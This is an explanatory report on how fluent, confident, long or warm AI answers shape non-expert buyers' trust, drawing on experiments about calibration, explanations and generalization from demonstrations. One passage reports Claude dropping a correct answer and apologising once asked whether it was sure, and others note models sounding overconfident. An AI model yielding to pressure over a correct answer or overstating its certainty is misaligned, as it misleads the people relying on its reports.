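# How fluent answers shape non-expert buyers' judgments of AI capability

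## What a fluent answer can and cannot tell a buyer

Organisations buy AI systems for work that the people who sign the contract cannot always check. A hospital director may approve a system for clinical notes, or a finance director one for reviewing leases. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. A non-expert buyer is anyone who chooses, pays for or approves such a system without being able to check its answers in the field where staff will use it. The term includes very clever people, such as a surgeon who buys an AI tool for contracts.

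Suppose a logistics manager who does not know customs law must choose between two assistants to answer questions about it. She asks both the same dozen questions. Assistant A replies in clear paragraphs, giving the tariff code and then a reason. Assistant B rambles, and twice it offers two possible codes and recommends asking the customs office for a ruling. She prefers A. She may well be right, but her preference mixes judgments about the prose, the answers and the system, and each judgment needs different evidence.

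A buyer can judge an answer's fluency, meaning how smooth, well formed and easy to read it is, without help. To judge whether the answer is right, she needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the system. For a customs question, this could come from a customs broker or a binding ruling, but not from the assistant that gave the answer. The system's capability is harder still to judge, because it is how often the system gets a defined kind of task right over many tasks and repeated tries. A dozen correct answers are a small sample, and the same question may get a different reply tomorrow.

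Assistant B's hedging raises the separate issue of expressed confidence, which is how sure an answer sounds in words or in a stated percentage. Confidence is useful to a buyer when it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches accuracy, so that 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are right. But a source that gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and always claims to be 50% sure is perfectly calibrated but no more capable than a coin flip. B's two hedges might therefore come from a system that detects hard cases well or from one that is weak at customs law, and she cannot tell which without knowing the correct answers.

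### Fluency as evidence

Judging competence by prose used to be reasonable, because a person generally had to know something about tariff classification to write three clear paragraphs on it. This fits a more general idea from biology, Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable when sending it burdens the sender. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies the principle to machine-written text. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that a confident human speaker also risks their reputation if the confidence proves unearned.

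Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much such a clue is worth:

*chance of competence, given fluent prose = (share of competent sources that write fluently × starting chance of competence) ÷ share of all sources that write fluently*

As an invented example, suppose 100 of the manager's 200 possible sources are competent. If 90% of the competent sources and 30% of the incompetent ones write fluently, 120 sources are fluent and 90 of those are competent. Fluent prose then raises the chance that a source is competent from 50% to 75%. If fluent writing becomes easy to produce and the shares rise to 98% and 95%, 193 sources are fluent and 98 of those are competent, so fluent prose raises the chance only to about 51%.

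| | Competent sources that write fluently | Incompetent sources that write fluently | Chance of competence after fluent prose | Chance of competence after clumsy prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good writing is costly | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Good writing is cheap | 98% | 95% | 51% | 29% |

The important figure is the ratio between the two shares, which falls from 3 to about 1.03. Clumsy prose is still a mild warning in the second case, but only 7 of the 200 sources produce it, so buyers seldom see it. Fluency has not become a sign of incompetence either, so a buyer who had good grounds to start at 90% would still be at 90% after reading the fluent answer.

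Nobody seems to have measured these shares for AI products, but economists have studied a similar change in written job applications. Employers on the job platform Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, and a tailored application used to help them choose. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers hiring for coding jobs there paid a premium for more tailored applications before language models came into wide use. The premium then disappeared, according to Stehlík's (2025) summary of the result in *Making talk cheap*. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined a cover-letter tool on the same platform and found that the workers with the weakest writing skills improved most. This corresponds to the rise from 30% towards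 95% in the example, because the tool improves the writing of the group that bad writing used to identify. *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise concludes that language models help lower-quality applicants most and make cover letters less informative.

The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting interview about his paper of the same name, that generative AI reduces the differences between people under some conditions and reveals skill more clearly under others. The result depends on who gains more from the tool. Similarly, prose would still help buyers choose between assistants if the more capable models wrote noticeably better than the weaker ones. But weak models now write well too, and models differ much less in their prose than in the quality of their answers.

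### How people respond to ease and confidence

Bayes' rule gives the conclusion a reader should draw. Psychologists had collected a good deal of evidence on what people actually conclude. Most of it predated chatbots, and all of it concerned human sources or plain statements.

Ease of reading alone can make a claim seem truer. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students judged statements true more often when they appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read, than in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Colour has nothing to do with geography, so ease of reading must have caused the difference. The effect was small, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, compared with about half a standard deviation for hearing a statement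 repeated. In a review of the field, *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list other sources of ease, including the print font, the legibility of handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. A well-edited paragraph offers more than legible colour, so the size of the colour effect is a poor guide to how much such a paragraph would affect a buyer.

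People can also unlearn the habit. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which participants first saw statements whose truth they knew. For one group, all the easily legible statements were false and all the faint ones true. When this group later judged unfamiliar statements, they were more likely to judge the faint ones true. So people seem to learn the link between ease and truth from experience, and different experience can reverse it. The retraining worked, however, because participants could see which statements were false, and a non-expert buyer has no such series of examples.

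Lectures are closer to the buyer's case because the polish is in the delivery of real content. In 2013 Shana Carpenter and three colleagues found that students who watched a fluent lecturer believed they had learned more than students who watched a halting one, though they remembered no more. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, repeated the design with a 22-minute video in which the same instructor spoke either hesitantly or in a strong, confident and deliberate manner. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reported the result given in the title of their paper, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. However, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, found that delivery can also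 affect what students learn. The safer reading is that good delivery sometimes helps learning, but that students' sense of having learned is a poor measure of whether they did.

Confidence sways people in a similar way. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers called the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, but two thirds of participants would rather have hired the overconfident one. They also thought that adviser more knowledgeable. Price and Stone called this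 inference from confidence to competence the confidence heuristic.

Other experiments appeared to contradict it. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested what happens when a confident person turns out to be wrong. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, recounts that 48 students read versions of a trial transcript. A witness who was absolutely sure seemed more credible than one who admitted doubt, but less credible once the transcript exposed an error about when a thief had left the room. In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave contradictory accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident one at first, but switched to the unconfident one after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney's explanation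 is that people presume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about how well it matches accuracy.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested how people treat confident advice when they do or don't learn whether it was right. Participants, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate and could then revise their guesses. The advisers were either very sure (95% on average) or unsure (30%), and either right every time or wrong every time. When participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, whom they followed depended on accuracy, and they rated the confident but wrong adviser lowest. When they did not learn this, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's, and accuracy made no difference.

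A third group could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. This is the most troubling result for anyone about to buy an AI system, because the adviser's confidence made people less likely to buy the information that could have shown that confidence to be unjustified. The game had small stakes and 126 players, so the direction of the gap matters more than its exact size.

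Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tend to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation itself seems very certain. The same experiments showed that advisers can look more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more, so a manager who trusts an answer because it is hedged is still judging it by how it sounds.

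### A model's fluency is real

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes a reason these habits might serve people especially badly with language models. He starts from epistemic vigilance, a theory by Dan Sperber and colleagues that people monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it and accept it by default if they find none. He calls a model's fluency, helpfulness and lack of visible self-interest "honest non-signals". They are honest because the model really has these properties, and non-signals because they do not carry the information they would in a person. A person needs knowledge and effort to write fluently on a hard subject, whereas a model writes false statements as fluently as true ones.

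Maynard argues that people who discount advertisements may not discount a model's answers in the same way, because an advertisement looks as if it took little effort and comes from someone with something to sell, whereas a model's answer looks like the product of effort, addresses the reader's own question and comes from a system that earns no commission. The last point is only partly true for a buyer, because the vendor does earn a commission.

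Maynard calls his argument "hypothesis-generating rather than hypothesis-confirming", and its parts have uneven support. The research on ease and judged truth is solid, but nobody had directly tested the claim that models get past people's vigilance in this particular way. He expects weaker effects when people know they are making a consequential decision and when they compare several sources, and the customs manager is doing both. But he also expects stronger effects when people lack the knowledge to verify a claim and when errors pass unnoticed, which describes her too. He overstates one point when he treats models as having no native way to signal the limits of their knowledge. Models sometimes decline to answer, and they differ widely in how often they guess instead.

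The strongest models of late 2026 are highly capable, and on many questions they will be right more often than the person asking. But their good and bad answers read alike. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, describes tools that may make fewer errors than before but deliver the remaining ones in polished, very confident language. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who uses the word "epistemia" for taking plausible language as a substitute for truth, also thinks the number of errors is not the main danger. He goes on to argue, in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, that models cannot represent truth at all. That claim is contested, but buyers would face the same problem even if it were false.

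In *Honest Non-Signals*, Mishra (2026) describes showing Claude an altered version of a well-known optical illusion in which one circle really was larger than the other. Claude correctly identified the larger circle, but when Mishra asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said the circles were equal. Someone who could not see the picture could not have told from the wording which reply was right. Mishra also warns that distrusting every answer is as badly calibrated as trusting every answer.

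Reber and Unkelbach, who defend fluency as a guide to truth, calculate how likely a fluent statement is to be true when people have met it before. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The probabilities that a true statement and a false one will be fluent then cancel out in Bayes' rule, and the chance that a fluent statement is true equals the proportion of true statements among those a person meets. On their account, believing fluent statements is a good policy as long as most of them are true. If an assistant gets 95% of customs questions right, the manager who accepts all of its next 200 answers will be right about 190 times, and it would be foolish to reject them all. But the 95% comes entirely from the assistant's capability. If all 200 answers read equally well, she can't use the prose to find the ten or so that are wrong, and an assistant that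 got 60% right could have written 200 answers that read just as well.

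## Judging a single answer by its length, tone and polish

In practice, answers differ in wording and detail, so the manager may hope to spot the wrong ones by a vague phrase or a thin explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people spot wrong answers and compared them with the models that wrote the answers.

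The comparison is possible because a language model computes a probability for each word it might write next. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the highest probability among the letters A, B, C and D as the model's internal confidence. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own short answer, had it reply "true" or "false", and used the probability of "true". Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities.

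OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test that ranges from school subjects to professional exams. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered trivia questions. The team then selected about 350 questions for each model, spread across low, medium and high internal confidence, and the models got between 50% and 63% of these right. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with one model's answers and its ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

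Two scores compare these estimates with the model's internal confidence. The first, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy:

*calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in the bin − share of right answers in the bin|*

A perfectly calibrated source scores zero. The second score, known as AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

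*AUC = pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer*

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs. An invented set of ten customs answers illustrates both gaps.

| Answer | Right or wrong | Model's internal confidence | Manager's confidence |
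|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | Right | 90% | 78% |
| 3 | Right | 85% | 98% |
| 4 | Wrong | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | Right | 75% | 66% |
| 6 | Wrong | 45% | 62% |
| 7 | Right | 40% | 86% |
| 8 | Wrong | 35% | 82% |
| 9 | Right | 30% | 70% |
| 10 | Wrong | 25% | 74% |

Calibration error can be calculated with two bins, one for confidence above 50% and one for confidence below it. The model's upper five answers have an average confidence of 85%, and 80% of them are right. Its lower five average 35%, and 40% are right. Both bins are off by 5 points, so that is the model's calibration error. The manager's estimates all fall in the upper bin and average 80%, but only 60% of the answers are right, so her error is 20 points and the calibration gap is 15 points. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The model's confidence is higher for the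 right answer in 18 pairs, an AUC of 0.75, and the manager's is higher in 14, an AUC of 0.58. The discrimination gap is therefore 0.17.

The manager could reduce her calibration error by subtracting 20 points from every estimate, but her AUC would not change, because her estimates would stay in the same order. The discrimination gap is more serious than the calibration error for someone deciding which answers to act on.

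The actual gaps were similar. The models' AUCs were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, and people's were 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. People's calibration error was also much higher than any model's, at about 29 points when they judged GPT-3.5. On the multiple-choice questions, this error came mainly from overestimating the models. People who thought they knew a subject well did not judge GPT-3.5's answers on it detectably better. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

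The size of the calibration gap depends on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models found hard, and on an easier set an estimate of 80% might have been fair. The models also date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones get far more such questions right. People therefore have more reason to trust an answer now than in the experiment, but higher accuracy does not by itself make the remaining errors easier to spot. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested chatbot answers with several kinds of label showing sources or confidence. Before participants learned which answers were correct, they trusted the right ones more than the wrong ones by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the type of label made little difference.

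### Length

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations in three lengths. Depending on the model, the long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The barest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. People were more confident in short explanations than in the barest version, and more confident still in long ones. The Bayes factor for the step from short to long was 25, so the data fitted a real difference 25 times better than no difference. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the barest version, and the data favoured no real difference between the two.

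The researchers offer two guesses about why models give such convincing explanations even when their internal confidence is low. Developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to choose detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after its answer, so the most likely next words may be those that support that answer. The researchers did not test either guess.

A larger and more recent experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), supports the main finding. The researchers gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictitious assistant, Theta, that was wrong half the time. When Theta gave only its answer, people agreed with 67% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones. Agreement was higher for wrong answers because the researchers had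 picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding a one-paragraph explanation raised agreement to 78% for right answers and 83% for wrong ones.

The explanation also reduced the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% to 28%. Similarly, in Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing game, fewer people paid to find out whether an adviser had been right when the adviser was confident.

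People may catch errors more often in medium-length answers than in short or long ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, after putting a false conclusion into seven of the answers. They estimate that people caught the error 54% of the time in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But the margins of error are wide, and with only seven wrong answers split among three lengths, one unusually easy question could have produced much of the pattern. This evidence is too weak to justify asking a vendor for medium-length answers.

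Explanations do not always raise trust. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), they made no significant difference to how much people trusted a language model that drew up plans. Participants trusted a conventional planning program much more, which the study attributes to the correctness of its plans. Perhaps people who can see whether a plan works rely less on the explanation to judge it.

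### Assertive wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. Some opened with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's confidence rose and fell accordingly for all three models. This happened even though the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence. Both gaps were narrower in the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence.

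Smaller changes of tone can affect people without their noticing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture with a short moral scenario, along with a model's verdict and reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then changed a few words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

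| Tone | Readers who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

The confident tone made people less likely to object to the reasoning but barely changed their trust ratings. Part of the drop in objections may be fewer false alarms, because the percentages cover both sound and flawed reasoning, and readers reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Still, an assertive tone may make a buyer read less critically even when she feels that it hasn't changed her trust.

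A careful reader is likely to overlook missing steps. In the same experiment, people caught them only 39% of the time, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. Missing steps were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models. A customs answer that leaves out an exception would be an error of this kind, and nothing in the answer would alert a reader who had never heard of the exception.

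Models also tend to sound surer than people do. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared the advice that models and people gave to quiz takers, and found that the human advisers used hedging words roughly 40% more often.

### Formatting and polish

Friedman and colleagues note that comparatively little research has looked at layout features such as bullet points versus paragraphs. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts used ChatGPT to make some and were then interviewed. Eight seem to have based their trust on how clear the charts looked, even when the charts had design flaws they didn't recognise. But the study had no comparison group, and clarity is a real virtue in a chart, so the interviews can't show how much trust a neat layout would add to a wrong answer.

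Polished prose did not automatically earn higher ratings in an experiment on research summaries. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with a background in machine learning three versions of the same abstracts: one written by human researchers, one in which a language model had edited the human text, and one the model had written from the full paper. Readers could not reliably tell the versions apart, but they rated the edited version highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully machine-written one lowest.

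Polish therefore helped when added to a text written by people who knew the research, but machine fluency alone did not help. The study used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its readers understood the subject, so the customs manager would probably be less discriminating. The ratings recorded only readers' opinions of the abstracts, so they can't show whether the favourite version was the most accurate.

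### Warmth and human-like manner

Friendliness seems to affect trust less than apparent competence does. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 58 people chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about subjects from biology to relationships. Prompts set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately at a minimal, medium or maximal level. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Most of the competence effect, about 2 points, came from the step from minimal to medium.

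Those prompts may have changed what the answers contained as well as how competent they sounded. If the least competent version gave worse answers, people were partly responding to the quality of the answers, as they should. The experiment is therefore good evidence that warmth has a modest effect on trust, but weaker evidence that sounding competent has a large effect on its own.

Warmth clearly raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed, by 1.3 points, while competence had no detectable effect on them. Seeming human may not in itself increase trust much. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, found no significant correlation between how human-like they considered ChatGPT and how much they trusted it.

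Even a modest effect can do harm if it leads people to accept wrong answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment with 199 people that compared a chatbot's neutral replies to six factual questions with warm versions of the same replies, which had emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Half of the replies each person saw were wrong. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). The effect on agreement was less certain across right and wrong answers together (p = 0.08), and warmth did not measurably change how many questions people got right.

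*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a later study by the same three researchers, got a rather different result. In it, 407 people read about a fictional city whose experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. A warm tone alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Warmth had no detectable effect on trust or on people's decisions. Whatever the assistant's style, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it.

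Differences between the two tasks could explain this. The first asked factual questions with a correct answer, and people who were unsure may have relied on a friendly tone to decide. The second asked only for opinions about a public budget, where praise and emojis may have looked out of place. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, but they did not test this. Extra warmth may also have had little effect because participants already rated the neutral assistants as fairly warm.

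A chatbot's manner can also make people more careful. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones on the clearer cases. With a version presented as coming from the health department, they followed 90.5% of correct answers and 9.1% of incorrect ones, apparently because it slowed them down. But they had training in the field, and slowing down helps less when a reader does not know what to look for.

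### When hesitation does no harm

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that smooth delivery makes a machine look capable. Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, had people play an online game with a synthetic voice, in which the two took turns describing objects on a grid for the other to pick out. Some objects were visible to only one side. The voice spoke fluently to 30 players and hesitated with "uh" or "um" with another 26. Before the game, the two groups rated its competence and dependability about equally. Afterwards, the fluent voice's rating had dropped and the hesitant voice's had not, so the hesitant voice was rated higher.

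The spoken medium does not seem to fully explain the players' response. An "um" is more normal in conversation than in a written answer, but the halting lecturers in the experiments by Carpenter and colleagues were also speaking, and students believed they had learned less from them. The players also cannot have been responding to real doubt, because the hesitations were part of a recording. Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited a game in which neither side could see everything, and that the fluent voice seemed less true to the situation. Nobody has tested that explanation. A study could do so by having the voice hesitate only over difficult objects for one group of players and at random for another.

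The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that the players rated a partner, whereas the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments rated the chance that a particular answer was right. People can think better of a speaker for hesitating and still have less confidence in what they say next. Similarly, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that a chatbot kept more credibility when it corrected its own mistake than when an expert or a web page corrected it. One participant thought the chatbot seemed more honest because it was willing to check and correct its statements, even though the original statement had been false.

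An occasional "I'm not certain" may lower a buyer's confidence in that answer while improving her opinion of the assistant as a whole. Neither reaction is justified unless the answers it hedges tend to be wrong.

### What a reader can do without knowing the field

Asking for sources is the step with the best experimental support. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to Theta's answers that had no explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. Adding explanations without links had raised agreement with both. When answers had both an explanation and links, people agreed with 77% of the wrong ones, so the explanation cancelled most of the reduction that links had produced.

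The links help only if someone opens them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening the links may not explain the whole difference. The researchers had also checked that the sources were real and relevant, but a buyer can't assume that about an assistant's citations. The customs manager should open the cited ruling and check that it contains the claim and concerns the same goods. She may still misread it, but the ruling is at least independent of the assistant.

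In *The Decision to Verify*, people who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, while those who consulted other AI tools did somewhat better. But Yazan and colleagues built the study's questions around misleading or conflicting search results, so searching may work better on ordinary questions. A second AI tool can also make the same mistake as the first.

The manager can also reword the question and ask it again. If the assistant gives two different tariff codes for the same goods, at least one must be wrong, and she can tell this without knowing customs law. Matching codes are less conclusive, because a model can repeat an error. It makes sense to start a new conversation each time, so that the earlier answer doesn't influence the new one, and to change only the wording, because a different description of the goods may call for a different code.

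The evidence for this step is indirect. People take some account of contradictions they see. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. Agreement was 70% for the contradictory explanations and 83% for the consistent ones.

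But in an earlier pilot by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts, such as asking for more explanation or challenging the reply. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself. The follow-up prompts differed from a fresh, reworded question, and the pilot was too small to rule out a benefit. Still, it suggests that the manager should repeat a question to find disagreements between answers, and give little weight to agreement.

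Finally, she can compare answers without their formatting. She might ask both assistants for a tariff code and one reason in two plain sentences, or have a colleague remove the headings and bullet points and hide which assistant wrote which answer. None of the experiments described here tested this, but in Steyvers and colleagues' study, people were less confident in the barest answers and no better at telling which were right. Plain versions might therefore stop her from preferring Assistant A for its tidy paragraphs, but she would still need the customs broker to find out which codes were correct.

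## Judging a demonstration: what success on one task says about others

Suppose a customs broker checks Assistant A's dozen answers and finds them all correct. The contract would cover thousands of shipments and several kinds of work, from reading invoices to calculating duty, so the manager still has to infer from those answers whether the system can do the whole job. Anyone who watches a vendor's demonstration has to make the same inference, because an hour leaves time for only a handful of tasks.

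An AI system that can explain an obscure exception in the tariff may still fail to copy a container number from an invoice. With people, success at a harder task is usually good evidence that they can do an easier one, and someone who can explain that exception can almost certainly copy the number.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people take this step. They use the term human generalization function for the rule by which people, having seen a model answer one question, revise their belief about its success on another. They write it as

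*b(x | x′, f)*

Here f is the model, x′ is the question whose answer the person has seen, x is a different question, and b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer x correctly. If the manager gives Assistant A a 60% chance of calculating the duty on a mixed shipment, and raises that estimate to 75% after watching it classify a ceramic mug, then b is 0.75 for that pair of tasks.

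In an online survey, respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks. Fifty-seven tasks came from MMLU, the exam-style test that Steyvers and colleagues also used, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection meant to be difficult for language models.

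For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to the first did not change people's beliefs about the second. To find the pairs where it did, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict them from the text. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for predictions that used only whether the first answer was right, so people generalize in a fairly regular way. BERT predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would.

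A longer trial seems to affect beliefs about a wider range of tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks, in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten items, and people learned the correct answer after each one. Those who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant began the next with 3 to 4 points more.

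Biswas and colleagues count any such carry-over as a mistake because the tasks are unrelated. That standard is strict, since buyers can reasonably expect some general level of quality from one company's product. Even so, the carry-over means that a vendor who opens with the system's best task may raise a buyer's expectations of everything that follows.

### How a better model can do worse in use

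A standard test fixes the questions in advance and gives every model the same ones:

*score on a fixed test = sum over all questions of (the question's share of the test × 1 if the model gets it right, 0 if not)*

In practice, people decide which work to give a model, and their decisions depend on what they believe it can do:

*score in use = sum over all questions of (the question's share of the work people give the model × 1 if the model gets it right, 0 if not)*

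Vafa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is odd by human standards because students learn single-variable calculus first. A user who tries Model 1 soon sees that it can only do arithmetic, but one who tries Model 2 sees it solve some advanced problems and concludes that it can do all of mathematics. The table gives the three subjects equal weight.

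| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Score on a fixed test | Work the user gives it | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 33% | Arithmetic | 100% |
| Model 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | 67% | All three subjects | 67% |

Model 2 answers everything that Model 1 does and more, but a third of its answers in use are wrong. Compared with Model 1, it gives one extra right answer for every extra wrong one, so it is the worse choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is quite likely in customs work, where a wrong code can lead to a penalty.

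The researchers prove that a reversal like this is possible for any such pair of models, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows only that some pattern of use would produce it. To see whether people's actual generalizations might, they used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and compared them with the answers of eight models. Each answer earned points as follows:

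*points = b if the answer is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong*

People therefore score well by being confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones. The number α sets the cost of mistakes. With α at 1, the score suits a user who relies on a model whenever its chance of being right is at least 50%, and with α at 99 it suits one who requires 99%. The final score is the share of all possible points. These are the results for four of the eight models:

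| | 50% required | 90% required | 99% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that short interactions can make people overconfident about larger models and lead them to use those models for the wrong tasks.

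The table shows a reversal, but a small one. At the 99% level, nearly all the points come from wrong answers, and the scores imply an average confidence of a little over 60% in the wrong answers of both Alpaca and GPT-4. The scores are also divided by the possible points, which removes most of the credit a model would get for making fewer errors, so GPT-4 could still do less damage in total. It is safer to conclude that greater capability did not make a model's errors easier to predict.

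Some of the errors would have surprised almost anyone. Llama-2 (70B) worked out a quantity in economics but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, but got a nearly identical question wrong. People who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

### Judging a machine by what people find hard

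People who see a model do economics may expect it to be able to add. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes that this expectation comes from human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI system.

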